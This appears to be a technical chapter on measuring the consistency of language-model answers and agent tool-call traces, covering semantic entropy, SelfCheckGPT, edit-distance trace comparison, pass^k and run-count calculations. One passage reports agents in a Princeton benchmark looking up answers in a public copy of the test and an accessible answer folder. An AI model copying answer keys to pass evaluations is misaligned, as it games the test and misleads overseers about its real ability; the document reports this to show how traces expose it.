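Suppose a model summarizes a contract and the tester samples ten more summaries. If all ten support the sentence that names the supplier, that sentence scores 0. If only three support the sentence about the notice period, it scores 0.7, and the tester knows which clause to look up. This method requires many judgements, because checking a 20-sentence summary against ten others takes 200 of them.

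A version that needs less computation counts words or short sequences of words instead. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) generated a base reply at temperature 0 and a set of replies at a high temperature, then calculated how improbable the base reply's words were, given the words in the other replies. The score is 1 − exp(−a), where a is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If the words have a typical probability of 0.8, the score is 0.2, and if they have a typical probability of 0.1, it is 0.9. Datta and colleagues write that higher scores mean more consistency, but in the formula they print, higher scores mean less, so anyone reusing it should check the direction. Counting words also penalizes replies that differ only in harmless rewording.

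SelfCheckGPT suits reports, summaries and biographies, where a single score for the whole text could hide one sentence that changes from run to run. It only checks sentences in the chosen reply, so it can't detect something the other ten replies included but this one left out.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, wanted an entropy that rewording does not affect. Their method has three steps:

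1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts the first must accept the second, and vice versa.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

The second step takes the question into account, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to predict whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

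Suppose a tester asks a model ten times for a contract's end date and gets ten differently worded answers. Six mean 31 March, three mean 30 June, and one means there is no fixed end date.

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends on 31 March | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Ends on 30 June | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| No fixed end date | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1.0** | **0.90** |

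The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. If every wording counted as a different answer, there would be ten groups of one and the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten runs. It would also be 2.30 if all ten answers meant 31 March in different words, so ordinary entropy would not distinguish a model that always gives the same date from one that gives ten different dates.

The shares in this example come from counting answers. This is the discrete version of semantic entropy, and it works with any service that returns text. Kuhn and colleagues instead used the probability of each answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Many services do not return these probabilities. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, so they count for less unless the tester corrects for length. However, counting ten samples can only produce shares in steps of 0.1.

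Scores from different programs may not be comparable, even for the same answers. Kuhn and colleagues' printed estimate averages −ln p over the groups, giving each group equal weight however many answers it contains. For the contract example, this gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. Before reusing a cut-off from another implementation, it is worth checking that both use the same formula and logarithm base.

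Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on open-weight OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used questions from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and CoQA, in which the model answers from a passage of text. Semantic entropy was a better predictor of whether an answer was right than ordinary entropy, similarity of wording, or asking the model whether its own answer was true. Its advantage grew with model size, and fewer than 20 samples were often enough.

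Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in *Nature* in 2024 to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) contrasts these errors, which depend on irrelevant things such as the random seed, with others that the method does not target. A model may repeat a misconception that was common in its training text, produce a falsehood that its training rewarded, or reason wrongly in the same way each time. Semantic entropy has no particular reason to be high in any of those cases. It also cannot detect when a model always skips the same step and reaches the same result.

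### When the grouping is wrong

Semantic entropy depends on grouping answers correctly by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that DeBERTa judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Grouping ten answers that all differ in meaning takes 45 pairwise comparisons. If the TriviaQA error rate of 7.3% applied to each, about three would be wrong.

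A single grouping error can change the conclusion. If all ten answers agree but the program wrongly splits one off, the groups are 9 and 1 and the entropy is 0.33. If the program wrongly merges the groups for 31 March and 30 June in the contract example, the group sizes and entropy are the same. The tester would get the same score for a model that gave one answer all ten times and a model that gave three different answers.

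The order of the answers can also matter. To save time, programs usually compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group. This is safe if A matching B and B matching C guarantees that A matches C. That holds for true equivalence, but it may not hold for an imperfect judge's decisions. Suppose the judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first and represents the group, B joins it but C doesn't, whereas if B comes first and represents the group, both A and C join.

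Some researchers group answers by similarity instead of entailment. Datta and colleagues used a multilingual model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped answers whose similarity exceeded 0.75, a threshold that native speakers on the team helped choose. This method avoids the need for an entailment model in every language, but it may well group "within 30 days" with "within 60 days" because the phrases are similar and concern the same subject. Newer variants use degrees of similarity instead of all-or-nothing groups, but Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the results still depend on how the program measures similarity.

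Long answers are the hardest to compare. "The contract ends on 31 March, with three months' notice" entails "The contract ends on 31 March", but the reverse is not true, so a strict judge puts them in different groups even though they don't conflict. If ten summaries make the same nine claims and each adds a different tenth, no summary entails another, so the semantic entropy is 2.30, the same as for ten unrelated summaries. A lenient judge may make the opposite mistake and overlook one changed figure in a page of matching text.

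Breaking each answer into separate claims helps when comparing them. In Cherif's version of self-consistency, the agreement between two replies is the number of claims they share divided by the number of different claims in both combined. Two of those summaries share nine of their eleven different claims, so their agreement is 0.82. The result still depends on how a program divides the text into claims and which claims it treats as the same.

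The tester can often avoid this problem by asking the model to give its final answer in a fixed format, such as a date written as year, month and day. Exact match is then enough, and semantic entropy is only necessary for answers that have to be free text. A tester who uses semantic entropy should read a sample of the groups of answers, especially those that produced scores near the cut-off.

### How well the measures find wrong answers

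Researchers usually compare these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. All the comparisons below test how well detectors identify wrong answers, not whether the model followed a procedure.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) tested semantic entropy on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.657 to 0.778, which is high enough to help decide which answers to check first but too low to settle any single case. Word-similarity and prompt-based versions of SelfCheckGPT did worse on the model for which the comparison is clearest, with values between 0.548 and 0.685. The questions had short answers, so SelfCheckGPT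 could not use its main advantage.

Many of the missed errors were identical in every run. For one model and one set of questions, about 12% of the hallucinations were the same in all ten runs. Li and colleagues therefore trained the models further on several wordings of each correct answer, hoping they would vary their answers more when unsure. With the best variants of this training, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.732 to 0.839 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.778 to 0.816 for Llama-3-8B. Ordinary additional training, without the varied wordings, raised Qwen's score to 0.803, so the variety accounts for only part of the improvement. Someone testing a commercial model as it stands can't use this method, because it requires retraining the model.

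Cherif compared six detectors using four very small models (up to 3 billion parameters) and 600 answers. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer had the highest AUROC, 0.688, followed by self-consistency with 0.638. Semantic entropy gave correct answers more suspicious scores than wrong ones. This result calls for caution because each sampling method used only five replies, and pooling subject areas whose hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37 may have distorted the ranking. Still, it shows that a tester should check a detector on answers known to be right or wrong before trusting it with a new model.

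The evidence on languages with little training data seems more encouraging. Datta and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, when asked in English or German, but answered wrongly in the other three languages. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training data. The detectors' performance often fell several times less, and was sometimes better than in English. Detectors that read the model's internal activity did better than SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, but they need access to that activity and labelled training examples, and they worked poorly in a language they had not been trained on.

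A detector that holds up in this sense can still leave users much worse off in one language than in another. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in both languages. If the model is right 90% of the time in the first language, 4% of the unflagged answers are wrong. If it is right only half the time in the second, 27% are. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on the share of wrong answers. A tester working in Bengali needs a baseline in Bengali, and should expect agreement there to be weaker evidence.

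### Right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind test from November 2026, uses repetition differently. It contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form families of four closely related questions. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four attempts at each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

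Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and solved every family at least once. On average, these five solved 85.8% of families in every attempt, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All 18 models solved more families at least once than in every attempt, by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

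Answering correctly every time is a stricter requirement than giving the same answer every time, and measuring it requires an answer key. If the correct number of mugs is four and a model answers five in every attempt, its agreement score is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0, but its success rate is 0. But when a question has only one correct answer, a model that gets it right every time also gives the same answer every time.

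The best models' figures also suggest that their mistakes cluster. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on every prompt, independently of its other attempts, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The actual average is much higher, at 85.8%, so the errors must all fall in a minority of families. An average rate of disagreement can hide the same pattern, so the scores for individual inputs are worth checking.

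Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the prompts are not a fair sample of easy questions. The gap also doesn't directly measure output variance, because a model can fail a family either by changing its answer to one question between attempts or by giving the same wrong answer to one of the four questions each time. Re-running identical input would reveal only the first kind of failure.

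## Comparing what an agent did

Two runs of an agent can take different steps and return the same answer, so comparing only the answers misses the difference. If a procedure prescribes the steps, the traces are better evidence than the answers of whether the agent followed it. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring an agent's whole trajectory, because its reliability depends on how it acts throughout a task.

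Princeton University researchers describe an extreme case on their results website, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. They found it while checking their own tests, in which agents had to answer questions by browsing the web and reading files. In many cases the agent went straight to a public copy of the test and looked up the answer. The answers were also in a folder that the agent could open. The researchers have since blocked access to both. An agent that copies from an answer key will be right every time, so comparing its answers with each other or with the key would not reveal the copying, but the trace records the visit to the page.

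### Comparing sequences of tool calls

Suppose an agent has to pay an employee in euros for a travel claim made in dollars. The procedure has four steps: open the claim, look up the exchange rate, convert the amount and record the payment. In all five runs, the agent records a payment of €184.

| Run | Tool calls, in order |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | open, rate, convert, record |
| 4 | open, convert, record |
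| 5 | rate, open, convert, record |

The agreement score is 1, but run 4 never looked up the rate. The model must have remembered or guessed one that was close enough. Run 4's €184 is an ungrounded answer, meaning a correct answer from a run that did not carry out the required steps.

The quickest way to compare the traces is to count the distinct sequences, of which there are three. Another way is to calculate the share of runs that follow the most common sequence, which here is three out of five, or 0.6. Neither measure accounts for how different the sequences are, so a run that makes one extra call counts the same as a run that does something else entirely.

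Edit distance does take this into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence puts short and long runs on the same scale:

tool-sequence similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence

The score for a set of runs is the average of the scores for all pairs. Runs 1, 2 and 3 are identical, so the three pairs among them score 1. Turning any of them into run 4 takes one deletion, which gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Turning any of them into run 5 takes two edits, because swapping two neighbouring calls takes a deletion and an insertion, so those three pairs score 0.5. Runs 4 and 5 differ by one insertion and score 0.75. The average over the ten pairs is 0.75.

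The swap in run 5 lowers the score more than the missing step in run 4, although looking up the dollar rate before opening the claim is probably harmless. Edit distance doesn't account for which steps matter. When the procedure is fixed, a tester should also compare each run with the required sequence, since five runs that all skip the look-up would have a perfect similarity of 1.

The first point of divergence is the step where traces begin to differ. Run 4 first differs from runs 1, 2 and 3 at the second call, and run 5 differs from all the others at the first. Some researchers report the earliest difference among all the runs, which is step 1 here. Others average over the pairs of runs that differ, which gives about 1.4. The measure is useful for debugging because later differences often result from the first one.

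### Comparing the inputs

Agents can call the same tools in the same order but give them different inputs. Argument consistency measures the overlap between the inputs of two matching calls:

argument consistency = inputs that the two calls share ÷ different inputs in both calls combined

An input here means a field together with its value. Suppose two runs both email Alice with the same address and subject but word the message differently. The two calls contain four distinct inputs, two of which they share, so the score is 0.5, even though only one of the three fields differs. If both runs first looked up Alice's address in the same way, that step scores 1 and the average across the two steps is 0.75.

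*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, by the independent researcher Abel Yagubyan, uses this measure and matches calls by their position in the trace. This misaligns the calls when one run makes an extra one. If the second run checks the calendar before it looks up Alice, its calendar check is compared with the first run's look-up, and its look-up with the first run's email. Argument consistency is then 0, although both runs made the same two calls with mostly the same inputs. The tool-sequence similarity is still 0.67. A better method would be to line up the calls using the edits, then compare the inputs of those that match.

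The comparison is also literal, so "Alice" and "alice" count as different inputs even if the look-up ignores capital letters. A tester can first put dates, names and amounts into a standard form, as with final answers, but still has to decide which fields need to match. The amount of a refund should be identical in every run, while the wording of the accompanying message may not matter.

### Variation in actions and wrong answers

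Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether agents that vary their actions from run to run are more likely to be wrong. The agents answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each question requires facts from more than one passage. For each question, they had ten passages, only two of them relevant, and tools to search the titles, retrieve a passage and submit an answer. Mehta ran four models ten times on each question at temperature 0.7, 8,000 runs in total.

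| Model | Average distinct sequences in ten runs | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, at most two sequences | Accuracy, four or more sequences | AUROC for detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |

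Accuracy was between 82% and 87% when the ten runs produced at most two distinct sequences, and between 41% and 65% when they produced four or more. The instructions let the agent choose its own steps, so an extra search did not breach any procedure. The results therefore link variation to error but don't show whether the agents skipped steps.

The AUROC values are probably a little too high, because Mehta tried several measures of variation and reported the best one for each model. The entropy of the final answers was the best measure for finding errors by Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, while the number of distinct action sequences was better only for Gemini.

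Both kinds of comparison require several runs, whereas asking the agent how confident it is takes only one more question. But in a smaller test of 100 questions, each run five times, confidence ratings had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for variation between runs. Combining the two did not help. In Street's carbohydrate experiment, such ratings were also close to useless.

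Mehta scored generously, counting an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. When the two had to match exactly, Claude's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 43.6%, but variation was still linked to error.

Llama's runs diverged by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right on 71.7% of the questions where its runs diverged that early and on 85.8% of those where they diverged later. But the amount of agreement at step 2 predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. Mehta also reports that pairs of Llama runs matched only 27% of the time at step 2. This is hard to reconcile with half of the questions showing no divergence by then, so the two figures may well be based on different definitions of an action.

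Longer runs also produced more distinct sequences, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.74 depending on the model. Some of this is expected, because each extra step is another chance to depart from the usual route. The number of distinct sequences is therefore a poor way to compare tasks of very different lengths, and if runs are long enough, every sequence may be unique.

In a second test, Mehta ran the same four models on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software, and this time measured consistency by the coefficient of variation of the number of steps. Average run length ranged from 10.5 steps for GPT-5 to 81.8 for Gemini. Claude was the most consistent, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, the same order as on HotpotQA. This suggests that consistency is partly a property of the model, though four models is a small sample. The measure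 is also limited, because two runs can have the same number of steps without having any steps in common.

### Difficult questions

Hard questions can make an agent both vary its actions and get the answer wrong, so difficulty alone may explain some of the link between varied actions and wrong answers. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models, and classed 132 questions as easy, 32 as medium and 36 as hard.

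Among the easy questions, accuracy was still higher when there were few distinct sequences, by 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, but it was 0.5 points lower for Claude. Among the medium questions, it was 6 to 34 points higher for all four models, though some of these comparisons had as few as six questions in one of the two groups.

On the hard questions, the difference reversed for every model except GPT-5. In 61 cases, a model used at most two sequences on a hard question, and in 52 of these its most common answer was marked wrong. Mehta judged that about 30% of those 52 answers were correct but written differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". The reversal disappeared under a more lenient score based on shared words. But the remaining answers, roughly 70%, were real errors that the models reached through much the same steps every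 time.

Mehta also calculated partial correlations between the number of distinct sequences and accuracy, allowing for difficulty. A negative value means that more distinct sequences go with lower accuracy. The correlation was −0.49 for Gemini and −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama. For Claude it was 0.01, so almost no link remained.

Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, because Claude answered more than 90% of the easy questions correctly whether or not its actions varied. But Claude had plenty of room to do better or worse on the medium and hard questions. The difference in accuracy between questions where its actions varied and questions where they didn't was 6.4 points in the expected direction for the 27 medium questions and 5.8 points in the opposite direction for the 32 hard ones. These samples are too small to show whether variation in Claude's actions predicts its errors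 once question difficulty is taken into account.

The adjustment may also be too strong. A quarter of each difficulty estimate comes from the accuracy of the model under study, so adjusting for difficulty removes some of the error that variation is supposed to predict. Estimating difficulty from the other three models would avoid this. Someone who only wants to know which answers to check doesn't need to adjust for difficulty, because variation is a useful warning even if it only identifies hard questions. The adjustment matters more to someone who wants to treat variation as evidence of how the agent worked.

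### Why abstaining helped more than voting

Mehta compared two ways of using three runs. One was to take the most common answer, as in self-consistency. The other was to answer only if all three runs agreed. This is a form of selective prediction, in which the system abstains when a signal such as agreement is too weak.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a vote among three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
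|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by two percentage points at most. Abstaining raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the four models, but those models answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. For every 100 questions, Claude would get about 82 right and 18 wrong without abstaining, and about 54 right and 8 wrong with it. Abstaining may be worthwhile if mistakes are serious and a person can deal with the unanswered questions.

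Ten votes in Mehta's study improved Llama by 4.4 points and Claude by 2.0, and made Gemini very slightly worse. Voting had helped PaLM far more on mathematics problems, but PaLM had 40 votes and started from a much lower accuracy. A vote only helps if the right answer is the most common one, but abstaining can help even when every run is wrong, as long as the runs are wrong in different ways. Mehta adds that an agent's early mistake often commits it to a wrong route, so several runs may repeat the same error.

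The next table divides the questions by how much the agent's actions varied and by whether its most common answer was right. The columns do not add up to 100% because they leave out questions with exactly three distinct sequences.

| Distinct sequences and most common answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most two, right | 67.5% | 61.5% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
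| At most two, wrong | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Four or more, right | 10.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Four or more, wrong | 5.5% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 14.0% |

About 61% of Claude's errors occurred on questions where its actions hardly varied, compared with 25% of Llama's. This fits with Llama gaining the most from the vote. A tester who looked only for varying actions would miss most of the errors made by Claude, the most accurate model in the study.

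The table doesn't support Mehta's explanation that Gemini did poorly with abstaining because it had a high rate of errors with consistent actions. Gemini's rate is 9.0%, the same as GPT-5's. Gemini's three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of all questions, compared with 7% or 8% for the other models. Since only 9% of the questions combined a wrong answer with at most two sequences, roughly half of these shared errors must have come from questions where Gemini's actions varied more. On those questions, Gemini reached the same wrong answer through different sequences, and comparing final answers could not detect that.

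### A service that hid the variation

At first, Gemini's action sequences were identical in more than 99% of runs, even though Mehta had set the temperature to 0.7. The service did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p below 1. Top-p limits each next token to the most probable candidates, whose probabilities add up to the chosen value. After Mehta set top-p to 0.95, Gemini produced an average of 3.2 distinct sequences per question.

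Lowering top-p normally makes output less varied, so few testers would think to lower it to get more variation. If Mehta had accepted the first results, Gemini would have appeared by far the most consistent of the four models, while also being the least accurate. The earlier check with a short story would probably have exposed the problem before the main experiment.

Mehta also ran 20 of the questions five times each at temperature 0. Claude and Gemini repeated the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question, but 15% of Claude's answers and 25% of Gemini's were wrong, so comparing their actions across runs would not have identified any of these errors. GPT-5 and Llama still averaged 1.4 and 2.3 different sequences per question. Lowering the temperature hardly changed any model's accuracy.

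### Different tools or different inputs

HotpotQA agents only search and read, whereas many working agents also send messages and change records. Yagubyan tested 19 office tasks of this kind, such as finding Alice's address and emailing her that a meeting had moved. Six models performed each task ten times at temperature 1, producing 1,140 traces. The average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and the average argument consistency was 0.69, so the agents were more consistent in which tools they called than in the arguments they gave them.

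The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool sequences were identical. Someone who compared only the text would have concluded that nearly everything varied.

Yagubyan then scored each trace as correct or incorrect. When the tool-sequence similarity for a model on a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Argument consistency did not predict correctness at a statistically significant level, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in the inputs is harmless. Many of the differences were trivial, such as the wording of a search or the format of a date.

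Part of the link between similar tool sequences and correctness comes from the scoring. A trace counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool, so when one run out of ten skipped a required tool, both the similarity and the share of correct runs fell. The figures of 90.2% and 61.2% therefore don't come from two independent measurements, though this is less of a problem for testing whether an agent follows a procedure than for predicting good results. However, an agent that skipped the same required tool in all ten runs would have a similarity of 1 and no correct runs.

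The conclusion about inputs is stronger than the data support. The correlation with correctness was 0.32 for tool-sequence similarity and 0.12 for argument consistency, but with only 19 tasks, the true values could be much closer together or further apart. Some inputs obviously matter. If an agent refunds €50 in one run and €500 in another, comparing only which tools it called would miss the difference.

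Unclear instructions made the agents much less consistent. Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Argument consistency averaged 0.72 on the other tasks but 0.52 on these, and tool-sequence similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.79. The models' differences in argument consistency were small enough to be due to chance. Yagubyan therefore advises clarifying instructions before switching models, which agrees with the earlier advice to have two people try out a procedure first.

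When two traces differed, 60% of the time they did so within the first two calls. Yagubyan therefore suggests that a monitor could compare just those two calls with a reference trace. But most of the tasks needed only one to three calls, so the differences could hardly have begun much later. The monitor would also miss an agent that skipped the last step of a procedure, such as sending a confirmation or recording a payment.

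The benchmark had only three or four tasks of each type, and the models tested, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025. Llama 3.3 70B had a much lower tool-sequence similarity (0.71) than the other five (0.87 to 0.92), so the averages may not describe newer models well.

### Success in any run and success in every run

Researchers often summarize repeated agent runs with two measures that have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has an 80% chance of success in each run, independently of the others, then for five runs

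pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997

pass^5 = 0.8⁵ = 0.33

A second agent might always succeed on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fail on the other 20. Its average success rate is also 80%, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 0.80. The gap between the two measures shows how much of the failure is intermittent. Pass@k is appropriate when someone can pick out a successful attempt, for instance by running a program's tests, while pass^k is appropriate for tasks where every attempt counts, such as issuing refunds to customers.

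A tester who has more than k runs can average over every possible set of k runs. If eight out of ten runs succeed, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.22. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 0.33, which tends to be too high because the true success rate is uncertain.

Mehta cites an early result from τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers. GPT-4o succeeded 60% of the time in a single run, but its pass^8 was 25%. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, pass^8 would have been less than 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

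### Princeton's consistency scores

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) defined twelve measures of agent reliability, four of which concern consistency. They tested 15 models on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 questions from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times.

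Their first measure, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, even if it gives five different wrong answers. The agreement score for those answers would be only 0.2.

An earlier version of the formula had an error that gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard site explains the correction. Scores from before and after the correction are not comparable, so it matters which formula a quoted score uses.

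Two other measures compare the agent's actions. One is the tool-sequence similarity described above, applied to all kinds of actions. The other compares the proportions of each kind of action, ignoring their order. It is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, which is the entropy of the averaged proportions minus the average of the two separate entropies.

In the travel-claim example, each of the four actions makes up a quarter of run 1, so the run's entropy is 2 bits. Run 4 omits the exchange rate, so each remaining action makes up a third, and its entropy is 1.58 bits. The average of the two runs' proportions has an entropy of 1.93 bits, so the divergence between the runs is 1.93 − (2 + 1.58)/2 = 0.14. Run 5 contains the same actions as run 1 in a different order, so their divergence is 0. Averaged over all ten pairs, the score for the kinds of action is 0.94, compared with 0.75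 for their order.

The fourth measure covers resources such as time and cost. It is e raised to minus the average coefficient of variation, so an agent with an average of 50% scores 0.61. The measure is useful for budgeting, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent followed a procedure. Resources make up a third of the overall consistency score, so the separate scores are more useful to a tester interested in procedures.

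Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more consistent in the kinds of actions they took than in the order they took them. The examples in the table come from the group's website, specifically Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, its equivalent page for GPT-5.2, and the pages on the GAIA benchmark and Google's models.

| Model and test | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Kinds of action | Order of actions |
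|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

If both scores use the same list of actions, the score for kinds of action can never be lower than the score for order. Reordering actions lowers only the score for order, and changing how often they occur lowers the score for order by at least as much as it lowers the score for kinds. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its direction. GPT-5.5's gap was 0.07 on τ-bench and 0.18 on GAIA, where the agent has much more freedom in how it does a task. If a procedure requires an identity check before a refund, a high score for kinds of action does not show that the check came first.

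GPT-5.5 succeeded much more often than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher. On GAIA, the group found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced. The least accurate of the 15 models on GAIA succeeded only 12.9% of the time, but its outcome consistency was 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's, because it failed so regularly. The site covers no models released after Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in May 2026.

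According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The Princeton group suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Some of the extra variation may also have come from random sampling. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature 0 where they could, but several of the larger models were reasoning models, which did not allow this and ran at their default settings.

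## Choosing the number of runs and the threshold

The experiments described so far used from three to more than 500 runs per task. The number needed depends mainly on how concentrated the model's guesses are. Testers don't know this before the test, but they can use a short calculation to find which kinds of guess a given number of runs would expose.

### How many runs expose a guess

Suppose a guessing model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and the runs are independent. All k runs give answer i with probability pᵢᵏ. Adding this up over the possible answers gives the probability that all the runs match, so

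probability of at least one disagreement = 1 − Σ pᵢᵏ

| How the model spreads its guesses | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over four answers | 75% | 94% | 99.6% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 4 |
| 50/50 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% | >99.9% | 6 |
| 70/30 | 42% | 63% | 83% | 97% | >99.9% | 9 |
| 90/10 | 18% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
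| 99/1 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 299 |

Three runs are usually enough to reveal guessing when the guesses vary widely, and ten are nearly always enough when the model guesses one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the guesses become more consistent, and no number will reveal guessing if the model always makes the same guess.

The last row also describes a model that follows the procedure but slips in 1% of its runs, so extra runs produce more false alarms as well as more detections. With two runs, disagreement is about nine times as likely from a 90/10 guess as from such a model, but with thirty runs it is less than four times as likely. Agreement across all runs becomes more informative, multiplying the odds of a 90/10 guess by 0.39 after ten runs and by 0.06 after thirty. A tester who can do many runs should count how many differ from the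 most common answer, and not treat a single differing run as proof of guessing.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent. As Mehta notes, that assumption fails if one run changes a database that later runs read. It also fails if the service returns stored answers.

### What identical answers show

After k identical answers, the other answers may still have some probability. If their combined probability is q, the model gives the same answer k times in a row with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on q at 95% confidence:

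q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The limit is 63% after three identical answers, 45% after five, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty. When the number of runs, k, is larger, 3 ÷ k is a good approximation. A tester needs 299 identical answers to lower the limit to 1%.

This calculation requires the tester to name the answer before the first run, which normally nobody does. The tester can instead take the answer from the first run and count only the later ones. Ten identical answers then count as nine confirmations and give a limit of 28%, so the correction hardly matters. With three runs it matters more, because the limit rises from 63% to 78%.

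### Mehta's bound and the gap in its proof

Runs often agree only partly, so Mehta gives a bound that applies to any agreement score. It limits the distance between the observed score and the true probability of the model's most probable answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, that distance is no more than

√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2k)

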